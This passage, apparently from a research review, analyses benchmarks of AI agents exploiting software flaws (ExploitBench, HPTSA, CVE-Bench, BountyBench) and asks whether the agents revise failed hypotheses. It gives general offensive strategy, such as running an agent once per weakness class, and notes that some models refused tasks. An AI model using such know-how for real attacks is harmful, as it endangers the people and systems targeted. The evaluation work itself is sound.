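| Flaws out of 41, without / with nudges | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 / 41 | 41 / 41 | 40 / 29 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 / 38 | 27 / 32 | 23 / 11 |
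| Gained control inside the sandbox | 35 / 37 | 13 / 22 | 16 / 8 |
| Reached memory outside the sandbox | 21 / 27 | 2 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Ran code of its choice | 18 / 16 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

When the researchers used OpenAI's Codex program as the scaffold, GPT-5.5 did run code of its choice on one flaw without nudges and on two with nudges. The scaffold therefore made some difference here, though much less than the choice of model.

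### What the nudges added

On the benchmark's website, Lee and Brumley explain in *Real exploitation is a ladder* that the nudges are automatic messages, "with no human in the loop". The test program sends one after 50 turns without a submission, one when three quarters of the turns are gone, and one when the model stops early. Two press reports mistakenly describe the nudges as human hints: The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* (2026).

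Unlike a hint from a human expert, which could have contained the better hypothesis, the automatic messages contain nothing about the flaw. They prompt the model to submit what it has, focus on the most advanced capability it can still reach, or keep going, so they affect whether the model persists far more directly than whether it revises its hypothesis.

Nudges made little difference for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not publicly available. Its average score was 9.55 capabilities out of 16 without nudges and 9.90 with them. Anthropic's own account, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), reports code execution on 21 flaws across both sets of runs combined. The model must therefore have succeeded on 13 flaws in both conditions, on five only without nudges and on three only with them. A five-to-three split could easily be due to chance.

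GPT-5.5 gained more, going from 13 flaws to 22 at the middle tier. Part of that gain may be credit for work it had already done, since one of the nudges is a request to submit that work. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with nudges, but technical failures ended about three times as many of its runs early.

### What the transcripts add to the scores

A score on this ladder does not show whether the model revised anything along the way. Lee read the Mythos Preview transcripts to check for cheating, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41417* (2026) reproduces a note on what they contained. The note says the model spent time "testing out hypotheses" and debugging, and compares it to a "fairly competent" browser security researcher. The Decoder attributes that comparison to Lee, who has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities.

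This testimony is informed, but it is one benchmark creator's overall impression, and the note does not include a count of how often a failed attempt led to a better one. Outsiders cannot easily count these cases themselves because the researchers published full transcripts only for the publicly available models.

The exploits for two flaws are hard to explain as copying. For one, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee had once discussed with an earlier exploit's author and dismissed as too complex. Cheng and colleagues quote a comment in which Lee wrote that no public information existed on this specific technique. An original plan is evidence against recipe following, but not by itself evidence of learning from failure, because the model could have hit on it at its first attempt.

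The other flaw, CVE-2024-0519, has no public exploit or bug report, and researchers had spent a year trying to reproduce it. In its three runs without nudges, Mythos Preview reached the faulty code and got no further. With nudges, it gained control inside the sandbox at least once, but it still averaged only four of the 16 capabilities.

Most of the other flaws have write-ups that a model could have seen in training. Lee and Brumley say that the models mostly recalled general techniques and applied them to the specific flaw, as human specialists do, but they do not claim to have ruled out memorisation. Recalling a technique and fitting it to an unfamiliar flaw falls somewhere between following a recipe and inventing an attack, and it takes more revision when the technique fits badly at first.

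The results also may not be fully independent. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits for running its models but took no part in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself and passed the results and transcripts to the researchers, who verified them. Bugcrowd, where Brumley is chief AI and science officer, sells training environments to AI developers, so it gains from interest in the benchmark.

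Everything in ExploitBench also comes from one program. Brumley told Infosecurity Magazine that the results would not necessarily hold for web applications, which most of the 2024 experiments targeted. The benchmark could support a version that withholds the patch, so that the agent must also find the flaw, but Lee and Brumley had released only the version with the patch.

### Stopping too soon

Most models in ExploitBench failed to get past the sandbox. Lee and Brumley argue that the models' reasoning held them back, rather than the limit of 300 turns. If the limit had been the problem, most failed runs should have used all 300 turns, but they ended with widely varying numbers of turns left.

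That argument assumes that an agent stops when it has nothing useful left to try. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) tested this in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, using the same 41 flaws, two other models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro) and a limit of 2,000 turns. When allowed to stop, the agents ended more than 90% of their runs early. When the researchers made them continue, DeepSeek's average rose from 3.07 to 4.90 capabilities and MiMo's from 3.02 to 5.39. In the continued runs, the agents also summarised their own history when the context filled up, so persistence may not account for the whole gain.

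The gains soon shrank. DeepSeek added an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600, when it was trying to stop in 42% of its turns. So the agents had given up too early, but making them continue helped only at first, because extra turns don't give new hypotheses to an agent that has run out of them.

The agents' notes help explain why they got stuck. In 83% of DeepSeek's continued runs and 49% of MiMo's, the agent wrote in its notes at some point that a capability was impossible to achieve. Some of these verdicts were wrong, since DeepSeek later achieved the capability in 10.6% of the cases that Kang and colleagues compared, and MiMo in 13.7%. Runs without such a verdict succeeded about twice as often, but this comparison is biased because success could come at any point in those runs and only after the verdict in the others. The verdicts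 may also be more a symptom of being stuck than a cause.

Still, declaring a capability impossible after a few failures is a distinct way to fail at revising a hypothesis. On the 120-hypothesis website, this would mean ruling out an entire class of flaw because three pages had turned out to be safe. An agent that does this gives its failed attempts too much weight, whereas GPT-4 gave its own too little when it stayed with one class of attack.

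### Moving a working exploit to a new target

An agent may have to adapt even when it starts with a complete exploit. In late 2026 the security company Hacktron gave five models the same working exploit for php2shell, a pair of critical flaws in the programming language PHP. Roughly 69% of the websites whose server language can be identified use PHP. The exploit had been written for one server configuration. Each model had to make it work against a copy of MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, on a differently configured server that the model could reach only through web requests.

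| Model | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Succeeded | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Succeeded | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM 5.3 | Succeeded only on its own local copy | More than 20 h | $26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Did not complete the first stage | More than 20 h | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Did not complete the first stage | More than 18 h | $120 |

All five models had the recipe, so access to it cannot explain the difference. Persistence alone cannot explain it either, since Kimi K3.1 Pro worked three times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol and cost nearly as much. GLM 5.3's result fits the lesson of the 120 hypotheses. An agent learns much more from a failed attempt on a local copy, where it can inspect the program and find out what went wrong, than from one made through web requests.

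Hacktron, a security company, ran this small test itself and reports one result per model. It designed the test to examine its suspicion that attackers were held back by having only openly available models, and the three open models were the ones that failed. If all five models were equally capable and two succeeded by luck, the chance that those two were the closed models would be one in ten. Hacktron does not analyse how each model responded to its failures, so some may have failed for reasons unrelated to adaptation, such as trouble with very long runs.

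Hacktron adds a second case, which was not a controlled test. Somebody had put a Bitcoin key on a server with a vulnerable version of PHP and invited the public to take it. Nobody could for about ten hours, and people cited this as proof that the danger of php2shell was exaggerated. But the server was showing only a fixed page and never ran the faulty part of PHP. A failed attack is evidence against a hypothesis only if the attack could have worked had the hypothesis been true. It was a human security researcher who noticed that attacks on this server could not have worked.

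Once the organiser had fixed the server, Mythos adapted Hacktron's existing exploits to it and had a complete attack working on a similar local setup within two hours of being asked. Other contestants kept crashing the real server, so Hacktron's researcher suggested attacking between crashes, and Mythos wrote a program to do so. It never completed the attack on the real server. Because the researcher came up with the new approach, this episode is weak evidence that the model can revise a failing plan on its own.

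### Two separate questions

Whether a flaw is known is separate from how much revision an attack requires. The description gap compares the two rows of the table below, but adaptive capability matters mainly in the right-hand column.

| | Little revision needed | Much revision needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Known flaw** | Running a public exploit against a target that it already fits | Getting from a patch to code execution in V8; moving the php2shell exploit to a different server |
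| **Unknown flaw** | A fuzzer crashing a program with a mutated input; a fixed checklist that happens to include the ticket site's flaw | Using the ticket site's refusals to work out how it checks ownership, and then finding a page where the check fails |

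## Teams of agents that search without a description

Without descriptions, GPT-4 tended to get stuck on one class of attack. Fang and colleagues attributed this to their scaffold, in which a single agent did everything. In June 2024, Zhu and colleagues, from the same group, published a scaffold designed to fix this, called HPTSA (hierarchical planning and task-specific agents). One copy of GPT-4 decides what to try, and other copies try it.

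### How the team divides the work

A single agent has to explore the website, plan the attack and carry it out within one limited context. HPTSA gives these jobs to separate agents:

- The planner explores the site and decides which pages and which kinds of flaw deserve attention. On the ticket site, it might tell the manager to concentrate on the login form and the invoice page.
- The manager chooses a specialist and sends it to work. It then reads what happened, and either runs the same specialist again with more detailed instructions or calls a different one.
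- The specialists attack the site. Four of the six each handle one class of flaw: cross-site scripting, SQL injection, cross-site request forgery and server-side template injection, in which a site runs a visitor's input as part of the code that builds a page. The fifth operates the vulnerability scanner ZAP, and the sixth is a generalist.

Every specialist has a browser, a terminal and tools for handling files. The researchers also gave the specialists documents collected by hand from the web, such as tutorials and a book on SQL injection. Judging by their titles, these are general guides to a class of flaw and don't cover the particular target.

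The manager gives loose instructions, and the specialists explore freely and write their own code. A specialist can stick to one class of flaw because changing course is the manager's job. If the team learns from its failures, this should show mainly in what the manager does after a specialist fails.

### Published flaws with the descriptions withheld

Zhu and colleagues tested the team on 14 flaws in open-source web applications. The catalogue published these flaws between 1 February and 24 May 2024, after the training data for the GPT-4 version used in the test ended in December 2023. The researchers call the flaws zero-days because whoever runs the target does not know of them, but they are simulated zero-days because they had already been published. The experiment can show whether a team can search without being told where to look, but not whether it would find flaws that human specialists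 had missed.

Henke (2025), in *AutoPentest*, a study of another hacking agent, went further and questioned whether the team really worked without a description, claiming that its developers had put the official CVE descriptions in the agents' prompts. This reading may come from the group's first preprint, in which Fang and colleagues wrote only that they had modified the prompts for each vulnerability. In the 2026 version, Zhu and colleagues explain that the changes supplied necessary information such as a user account, and they treat the description as an advantage that only a rival agent had. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because the developers kept the prompts private at OpenAI's request. But in the one attempt that they describe in detail, a specialist agent logged in and stopped before it reached the vulnerable part of the site, which would be odd if it had read where the flaw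 was.

### Two versions of the score

The first preprint reported a pass@5 of 53% and a pass@1 of 33.3% for the team of agents, and IT Brew's *Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting zero days* (2024) repeated the 53% figure for a wider audience. The version that Zhu and colleagues presented at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026 reports a pass@5 of 42% and a pass@1 of 18%.

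The test set changed between the two versions. The preprint refers to 15 flaws but lists only 14, and the researchers later replaced two of those. They also began requiring that they could exploit every flaw by hand, noting that some flaws become impossible to reproduce once the affected software version is unavailable. They do not say that the two discarded flaws failed this requirement or explain the lower score. The change in the test set could account for the fall in pass@5, which is equivalent to a drop from eight of 15 flaws to six of 14.

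The fall in pass@1 may not be real, because the preprint's 33.3% was probably a mistake. The preprint's cost estimate uses a success rate of 18%. The preprint also puts the team's pass@1 at 4.5 times that of a single agent without descriptions, which fits 18% for the team and 4% (three successes in 75 attempts) for the single agent. At 33.3%, the team would have had 25 successes, and no whole number of successes for the single agent would give a ratio of 4.5.

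### What the team achieved

Zhu and colleagues report many of their comparisons only as ratios, but the likely counts can be worked out. Five attempts at each of 14 flaws makes 70 attempts. Thirteen successes in 70 attempts is 18.6%, and six flaws out of 14 is 42.9%. These match the reported 18% and 42% if the researchers dropped the decimals. Applying the ratios to these counts gives the rest of the table.

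| Likely counts, inferred from percentages and ratios | Successful attempts out of 70 | Flaws exploited out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 agent with descriptions | Not given as a number | 11 |
| HPTSA with GPT-4 | 13 | 6 |
| Single GPT-4 agent without descriptions | 3 | 3 |
| MetaGPT | 0 | 0 |
| ZAP and Metasploit | 0 | 0 |

The single agent is the same one used in the earlier experiment, where it exploited one of 15 flaws without descriptions. It did somewhat better here, again without descriptions. The team exploited twice as many flaws as the single agent and succeeded in about four times as many attempts, narrowing the description gap from eight flaws to five.

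The team exploited three more flaws than the single agent, which is weak evidence that it can reach more flaws. Even if the team also exploited all three flaws that the single agent did, the two scaffolds differed on only three. If neither scaffold were better, all three differences would favour the same one a quarter of the time. The difference in successful attempts is larger, but repeated attempts at the same flaw are not independent evidence. Zhu and colleagues later included agent teams in their tests on the 40 flaws of CVE-Bench.

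In an earlier revision, Zhu and colleagues wrote that the informed agent had the vulnerability description. In the final version, from 2026, they wrote that it also had the vulnerable endpoints, which are the addresses on the site that accept the requests needed for the attack. An endpoint can save an agent a long search even after it has read the description. The remaining difference of five flaws therefore reflects both pieces of information, and the description alone might have made a smaller difference.

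MetaGPT, a general-purpose system of cooperating agents, exploited none of the vulnerabilities, so dividing the work among several agents was not enough. But MetaGPT was not built for hacking, so its failure is little evidence of what a well-designed rival team could do. For the same reasons as in the earlier experiment, the scanners' failure to exploit anything is also weak evidence.

The team gained its advantage without spending much more. An average attempt cost $4.39, compared with $3.52 for the single agent with descriptions in the earlier study. At an 18% success rate, each successful exploit cost about $24. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a human expert would cost $75, assuming it takes an hour and a half to explore a website. They caution that none of these figures covers a complete real-world attack.

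### Why more attempts did not help with every flaw

If every attempt at every flaw had an independent 18% chance of success, the share of flaws exploited at least once in five attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.18)⁵ ≈ 63%

That would be about nine of the 14 flaws, but the team exploited only six. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because 13 successes spread at random over the 70 attempts would fall on six or fewer flaws in only about one of 170 experiments.

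The team exploited six of the 14 flaws, succeeding in 13 of 30 attempts (43%) on those six. It failed in all 40 attempts on the other eight. Sorting the flaws by outcome exaggerates this contrast somewhat, because the team could easily fail five times on a flaw it had a small chance of exploiting. Still, some of the flaws must have been much harder for the team than others.

In the earlier experiment, GPT-4's successes with descriptions were not concentrated in this way. With a description, an agent knows roughly where to look on every target. Without one, the team relies on its search habits, and it finds some flaws fairly often and others hardly ever. Another attempt starts with the same habits, so it helps mainly on targets where the search was already close.

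### Nine runs against one website

The clearest picture of the team at work comes from its attack on flusity-CMS, a program for managing the content of a website. Two of the 14 flaws are in this program, one of them cross-site scripting and the other cross-site request forgery. In one attempt, the team made the following decisions:

1. The manager called the cross-site scripting specialist with general instructions. The specialist logged in with the account it had received, stopped before reaching the administration panel and returned a list of ideas.
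2. The manager ran the same specialist again. It opened the panel and planted a script in a post. This exploited a cross-site scripting flaw, but a different one from the flaw in the test.
3. On its third run, the specialist attacked a post again, then looked further into the panel and exploited the flaw in the test.
4. The manager switched to the SQL injection specialist, again with general instructions. Its three runs all began with an attack on the login page, which failed every time. The second and third runs went on to the panel and failed there too.
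5. The manager called the cross-site request forgery specialist and told it to concentrate on the panel's menus and actions. On its first run, the specialist carried out one of these actions normally, checked that it had worked, and built an attack that repeated the same steps. This exploited the second flaw in the test.
6. The specialist's other two runs tried to do the same with a different action, and failed.

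Zhu and colleagues see two signs of learning here. The team of agents focused on a specific page between the first and second runs, and it used findings from the SQL injection runs to narrow the last specialist's task. The researchers compare this behaviour to that of an expert human tester.

The narrower task is the better evidence of adaptation. After seeing several runs, the manager gave the last specialist more specific instructions than it had given the others, and these pointed to the part of the site where the flaw was. But the cross-site scripting runs had already succeeded in the panel, so the manager may have been following up that success instead of learning from the failed SQL injection attacks. The step from the first run to the second is harder to interpret. The first specialist had barely tested anything, so a second run that adapted would look the same as one that simply continued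 a little further.

Some of the decisions suggest that little information passed between runs. The SQL injection specialist attacked the login page twice more after the attack had failed. The last specialist's final run attacked the same kind of action as the previous run, which had failed, although a different action had worked two runs earlier. Repeated attempts can be reasonable if the method varies, but the published account doesn't show whether it did.

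Even so, the team gave up on SQL injection after three failures and found the right class of vulnerability next, whereas the single agent had not changed course. The second flusity-CMS flaw is probably the one on which Fang and colleagues had described GPT-4 getting stuck, since both combine cross-site request forgery with running code on the target. The researchers picked this one attempt to illustrate a success, so it shows that the team could change course but not how often it did.

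The second run also shows a drawback of scoring agents on one particular flaw. The specialist had found and exploited a different, real flaw without any description, but the attempt would have counted as a failure if it had ended there.

### Pages that nothing linked to

Zhu and colleagues explain two of the team's failures, and in both the agents never found the right page. One flaw was in a ticket reservation system, at an address that did not appear anywhere on the site or in the public documentation. The other was an SQL injection flaw in a hard-to-reach administrative part of a different application, with no visible input field to indicate to the agents or their tools that there was a database query to attack.

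On the 120-hypothesis website, every failed test ruled something out. But an agent that never learns that a page exists cannot form a hypothesis about it, and failing on other pages doesn't tell the agent where the missing page is. The SQL injection specialist would still have failed if the manager had sent it out many more times with better instructions about the visible pages.

The agents are still partly responsible, because an agent that had run out of visible pages could have inferred that there were others. Human testers know that websites often have pages with no links to them, and they routinely guess common addresses or use programs that try thousands of them. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding this kind of search to the system, by brute force or otherwise. With that addition, the team of agents might find both flaws without getting any better at learning from failure.

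The informed agent is told the vulnerable endpoint, which removes the obstacle that kept the team from exploiting these two flaws. Fang and colleagues' single agent, when given the description, had exploited a flaw in a ticket reservation system, apparently the same one the team missed. GPT-4 could therefore carry out the attack, and the team probably failed because it did not find the page. Zhu and colleagues do not explain the other six failures, so it is unclear how many had the same cause.

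### Removing parts of the team

Zhu and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one component and leave the rest, to learn which parts of HPTSA mattered. The counts below again come from ratios and percentages.

| Version of the team | Successful attempts out of 70 | Flaws exploited out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete HPTSA | 13 | 6 |
| One generalist in place of the specialists | 6 | 3 |
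| No documents | 6 | About 5 |
| Specialists called at random, with no hierarchy | 1 | 1 |

Replacing the specialists with a generalist halved both the number of successful attempts and the number of flaws the team exploited. Removing the documents also halved the number of successful attempts, but the team still exploited nearly as many flaws as before. Perhaps the specialists got the team to try classes of flaw it would otherwise have neglected, while the documents helped it carry out attacks it could already find. The difference between three flaws and five is too small to be strong evidence for this.

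The documents explained how to attack each class of flaw, though they did not describe the target, so the team had some guidance. It succeeded about twice as often with the documents as without them. A specialist still had to find a suitable page and fit the method to it.

The random version did worst, with one success in 70 attempts, fewer than the single agent achieved with no specialists. The manager's choices may therefore explain most of the team's success, but the number of runs could also have contributed. The team's attempt on flusity-CMS included nine runs by specialists, and Zhu and colleagues do not say how many runs each random attempt included. If it was only one, the random version had far fewer chances to succeed, and the result combines the value of choosing well with the value of trying more often.

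### A stronger model that copied its documents

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers, and changed the prompt only slightly. If a weak model had been limiting the scaffold, o3 should have raised the scores. Instead, o3 scored lower, with a pass@5 of 36% and a pass@1 of 16%, compared with 42% and 18% for GPT-4.

The difference is too small to show that o3 was worse. It is about one flaw in 14, or two successful attempts in 70, and another set of runs could easily reverse it. The appendix gives the fall in pass@5 as 8.6 points in one paragraph and 6 in the next. It is more surprising that o3, a model with stronger reasoning, brought no visible improvement.

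The researchers read the runs and found that in 30% of its attempts, or about 21 of 70, o3 copied commands directly from the supplied documents without adapting them to the website it was attacking. The addresses in those commands often did not exist on the target, so the site kept returning "404 Not Found" errors.

This is pure recipe following. A "404" error is unusually clear evidence against a hypothesis, because it means the requested page isn't there. An adaptive agent would look at the links on the actual site and change the address. Zhu and colleagues concluded that their scaffold needs a model that can adapt to its context "beyond memorization". The manager could read the failed runs and send a specialist back, but this didn't help if the specialist followed the same instructions from the manual again.

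Zhu and colleagues blame the copying for most of o3's shortfall, but they do not report how often GPT-4 copied. They also did not run o3 without the documents. These doubled GPT-4's success rate, but they could have distracted o3 and lowered its score.

Other agents have had this problem with documents. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 13 open-source hacking systems and two general coding agents on 22 web challenges. When they removed the reference material from six of the systems, three improved, one of them from 42 points to 57 out of a possible 130. In the logs, the material often did not match the target and led the agents to wrong hypotheses about it. It helped consistently only when it contained tested exploits for specific known flaws, which is when an agent least needs to adapt.

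### Whose adaptation is it?

The team and the single agent both used GPT-4, but the team succeeded in about four times as many attempts. The scaffold may have supplied the ability to change course, with the model only carrying out the scaffold's instructions. Later work gives this view some support. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) found that adding parts such as shared memory raised the share of subtasks that agents completed.

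 One of those additions let agents revise their plans after a partial failure.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) gives stronger evidence by testing a system that returns to earlier options when its confidence in the current one drops. With either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, the system took control of 12 of 13 practice machines, while the best rival scaffold managed nine. The rivals tended to commit to their first hypothesis too early, as GPT-4 had done in 2024. Letting the models reason for longer improved every scaffold by 6 to 10 points but did not close the gap between them. The system's developers ran this comparison themselves.

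But HPTSA's manager is itself a copy of GPT-4. The scaffold lets the manager read earlier runs and call another specialist, but the model interprets those runs and chooses which specialist to call. When Zhu and colleagues put two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, into the same scaffold, neither exploited any vulnerabilities. Llama refused 31% of the time, which accounts for part of its failure, but the open models also often repeated the same incorrect approach, even though the scaffold included a manager meant to prevent this.

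The balance may also shift as models improve. *Cochise* (2026) describes how researchers gradually replaced complex early scaffolds with simpler ones built around more capable models, although elaborate scaffolds still help small models. In the main comparison by Peng and colleagues, the two general coding agents, which had only simple prompts, scored 72 and 69 points and beat nine of the 13 specialised systems. The specialised systems scored between 18 and 88 points with the same underlying model. A scaffold can evidently make a large difference, but part of that range comes from bad scaffolds that hinder the model.

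How much a scaffold adds also depends on the task. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested a team of agents called ARTEMIS. On capture-the-flag puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with a simple scaffold, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. They then ran the agents, with permission, on a university network of about 8,000 machines and scored them on the difficulty and severity of what they found. GPT-5 scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS, 38.6 with OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 with the simple scaffold. Some of this advantage came from running for longer, since Codex stopped within 20 minutes and ARTEMIS continued for the full ten hours that were scored.

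ARTEMIS scored 95.2 with a different mix of models, so changing the models made at least as much difference as changing the scaffold, though each score comes from a single run. Lin and colleagues also gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that it had missed and humans had found, and it found each one in at least one trial. They concluded that it had more trouble recognising flaws than exploiting them. The scaffold kept the work organised over many hours, but it could not supply a hypothesis that the model had not generated.

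HPTSA's designers deserve some of the credit too. Nine of the 14 flaws were cross-site scripting, SQL injection or cross-site request forgery, and each class had its own specialist. By choosing these specialists, the designers had already narrowed the search to a short list of likely answers. The same three classes lead MITRE's ranking, and any experienced tester would have started with them, so the choice need not mean that the team was fitted to the test. But the designers write that they collected documents for "the specific vulnerability at hand" and customised the prompts for each flaw, so some of their knowledge of the answers may have reached the agents.

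In 2024, GPT-4 lacked the habit of moving on to the next class of attack, but a team of agents can make up for this without learning from its failures. In the highest-scoring system in Peng and colleagues' comparison, one agent explores the site and gives different suggestions to several identical agents, which pursue them at the same time and rarely communicate. None of them has to abandon a bad idea, because another is already trying a better one. This is an effective way to attack a website, but its success is poor evidence of adaptation.

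HPTSA could be doing much the same thing one specialist at a time. An experimenter could test this by replacing the manager with a fixed rota that calls every specialist equally often and gives each the same general instructions. If the rota did as well as the manager, the designers' list would account for most of the success. If the manager did better with the same number of runs, it would be using what earlier runs had revealed. Trying different models as the manager would then show how much of that ability came from the model. Zhu and colleagues did not run this comparison.

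## How much information an agent needs to succeed

Agents tested "with the description" may receive different amounts of help. In the second of the two 2024 studies, the agent given the description also had the addresses of the vulnerable pages. Comparing an agent given all the information with one given none can't show which piece it needed, so several benchmarks since 2025 have provided the information in steps.

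### What each piece of information saves

| What the agent receives | On the ticket site | Work it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target | The site's address | None |
| Class of flaw | Some page doesn't check who owns what | Testing for other kinds of mistake |
| Location | The flaw is on the invoice page | Searching the rest of the site |
| Full description | The CVE entry, with the missing check and its consequence | Working out what the makers got wrong |
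| Crash trace | None, since this flaw causes no crash | Finding the chain of functions that leads to the faulty code |
| Patch | The new lines that check ownership | Working out the exact condition that triggers the flaw |
| Working exploit | The steps for opening a stranger's invoice | Everything except fitting the exploit to the target |

The order in which benchmarks reveal information is partly arbitrary, since some give the vulnerability class before the location and others do the reverse. One can be much more useful than the other. On the website with 120 hypotheses, an agent that knows the class still has 20 pages to test, while one that knows the page has only six classes to test. If each test halved the remaining possibilities, the agent would need seven tests with no information, five if it knew the class and three if it knew the page.

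Telling an agent where the flaw is helps far more in a large program. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) draws its 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. The median project has 387,491 lines of code, and the median patch changes seven lines. If the flaw were equally likely to be in any block of seven lines, there would be about 55,000 places to look, and even an agent whose tests each ruled out half the remaining places would need 16 tests. The real saving is smaller, because flaws are not spread evenly and an experienced reader skips most of the code. The agent must also build an input that reaches the faulty lines and triggers the flaw, and knowing the location doesn't help with that.

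### Descriptions that hardly helped

CVE-Bench contains 40 flaws, all rated critical, and Zhu and colleagues tested agents with and without descriptions of the flaws. An agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight outcomes: making the site unresponsive, reading files on the server, creating a file there, reading the database, changing the database, logging in as the administrator, raising an ordinary user's privileges, or getting the server to send a forbidden request.

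They ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds, with up to 30 rounds per attempt and five attempts per flaw. Cy-Agent comes from a benchmark of capture-the-flag puzzles. AutoGPT is a general-purpose agent that criticises its own plans. T-Agent is the group's team of agents. They had added sqlmap to it, a program that automatically finds and exploits SQL injection flaws.

The published success rates conflict. The paper's introduction reports 13% for teams of agents and 2.5% for Cy-Agent, both with descriptions and five attempts, but its results section reports best rates of 13% without descriptions and 25% with them. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later study that lists CVE-Bench results over time, reports 10% without descriptions and 12.5% with them, apparently for five attempts. It also reports 8% without descriptions and 7% with them, apparently for single attempts.

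The lower figures are more likely to be right. They agree with the introduction, since 12.5% rounds to 13%, and with the abstract, which gives 13% as the highest rate. They also correspond to whole numbers of flaws (four and five out of 40) and of successful attempts (16 and 14 out of 200). On these figures, the best result with descriptions was one flaw higher than without them, and the success rate for single attempts was slightly lower.

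The agents mostly failed even with the descriptions, so the small drop without them doesn't mean that the agents searched almost as well as if they had known the answer. An agent that exploits 12.5% of flaws with descriptions can lose at most 12.5 percentage points without them, however badly it searches. GPT-4 had much more room to fall in 2024, when its success rate went from 87% with descriptions to 7% without. Zhu and colleagues add that the CVE descriptions are brief and general, so even agents that had them needed to explore the site and try several options.

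The scoring rule also narrowed the gap, because any of the eight outcomes counted and an agent could succeed through a flaw other than the one described. Over five attempts, AutoGPT did better without descriptions than with them, and Zhu and colleagues found from its logs that it had exploited easier flaws than the described ones. In their example, the description of a payroll program's flaw pointed to one page, but AutoGPT broke in through the login form. AutoGPT had the description in that run, so it either set it aside or failed to use it.

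A tool that searches automatically can also replace part of the description without any improvement in the agent's own reasoning. Reading the database made up 68% of T-Agent's successes without descriptions, compared with 30% with them. Zhu and colleagues credit sqlmap, which can find a flaw as well as exploit it. In one attempt, sqlmap had already found the flaw when the supervising agent told the specialists to write an attack by hand. After they tried 12 times and failed, the team changed course, but only by going back to sqlmap, which extracted the data.

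CVE-Bench's grading has changed since then. According to *CyberEvolver*, version 2.0 corrected problems that an audit had found in the original grading, and version 2.1.0 no longer counts uploading a file as a success and instead requires the agent to run code on the server. *CyberEvolver* also lists a February 2026 score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, taken from the report OpenAI published with the model. That score is for version 1.0, with the original grading, and apparently covers 34 of the 40 flaws.

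Unlike the 2025 entries, the entry for GPT-5.3-Codex has no label showing whether the model received descriptions of the vulnerabilities. If it scored 90% without them, adding them could raise the score by at most 10 points. If it had them, the score doesn't show how well it finds vulnerabilities on its own. In either case, exploiting vulnerabilities was no longer the obstacle it had been for GPT-4o, although the model's training data may have covered the ones tested.

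### From a class of flaw to a full report

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, used 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. They gave eight agents up to three attempts at each flaw, under four conditions:

- no information about the flaw, only the program, its source code and any logins the agent needed;
- the class of flaw, such as authorization bypass through a user-controlled key;
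- the class and the title of the original bug report;
- the full report.

Without information, the eight agents succeeded on 13 of 320 combinations of agent and flaw, or 4%. With the full report, they succeeded on 150, or 47%. Searching for a flaw and using a report on one took quite different abilities. OpenAI's Codex running o3 did best without information, exploiting five of the 40 flaws, but came only fourth with the report, exploiting 19, perhaps partly because it refused some of the tasks. GPT-4.1 in a simple scaffold exploited none without information but 22 with the report.

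The full report gives an agent more information than a CVE description. Bug reports usually list steps for reproducing the flaw, though often with gaps. Zhang and colleagues also supplied a script for checking whether the exploit worked, and details such as the identification number of the project to attack. The task was also different, because an agent with the report had to carry out one particular attack, while an agent without information could exploit any recorded flaw in that version of the program. The increase from 4% to 47% reflects both the added help and the change in task.

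Knowing only the flaw's class helped the agents, though less than the full report did. Zhang and colleagues totaled the rewards companies had paid for the flaws each agent found. The total rose from $9,700 without information to $18,705 with the class. Two of the eight agents earned less with the class than without it, probably by chance, since a single flaw can be worth thousands of dollars. The agents' success rates stayed close at this level and spread out only when the agents had the title or the report.

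Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker could get this kind of help without knowing anything about the flaw. The catalogue of weaknesses has fewer than 1,000 classes, so the attacker could run the agent once per class, telling it to look only for that class, and one run would have the right hint. The same method would work for location, with one run per file, since the median project in CyberGym has 1,117 files. This takes computing power and a way to recognise success, but the agent doesn't need to learn anything from the failed runs.

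The title of one bug report, for the data transfer program curl, included the CVE number, which Anthropic's Claude Code used to fetch the official page about the flaw. In other cases the models recalled a CVE number from memory. Agents mentioned a CVE number in 192 of the runs that gave them less than the full report, and the number was correct in 49. Only three of those 49 runs succeeded, all on curl with the title supplied, so remembering that a flaw exists seems to have been of little use for exploiting it.

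Some agents still had to adapt when they had the full report. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on the most flaws at this level, 27, and in 20 of those runs it tested its exploit before submitting it. In one task, the report described overloading a server by first creating a large amount of data on it. The server rejected the request, and the agent inferred from the error message that its account could only view data. It dropped that step, looked for existing data and built a different version of the attack, which worked. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same report and wrote a similar first attempt, but it submitted the exploit without testing it, so it never saw the error, and it failed.

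### Source code, crash traces and patches

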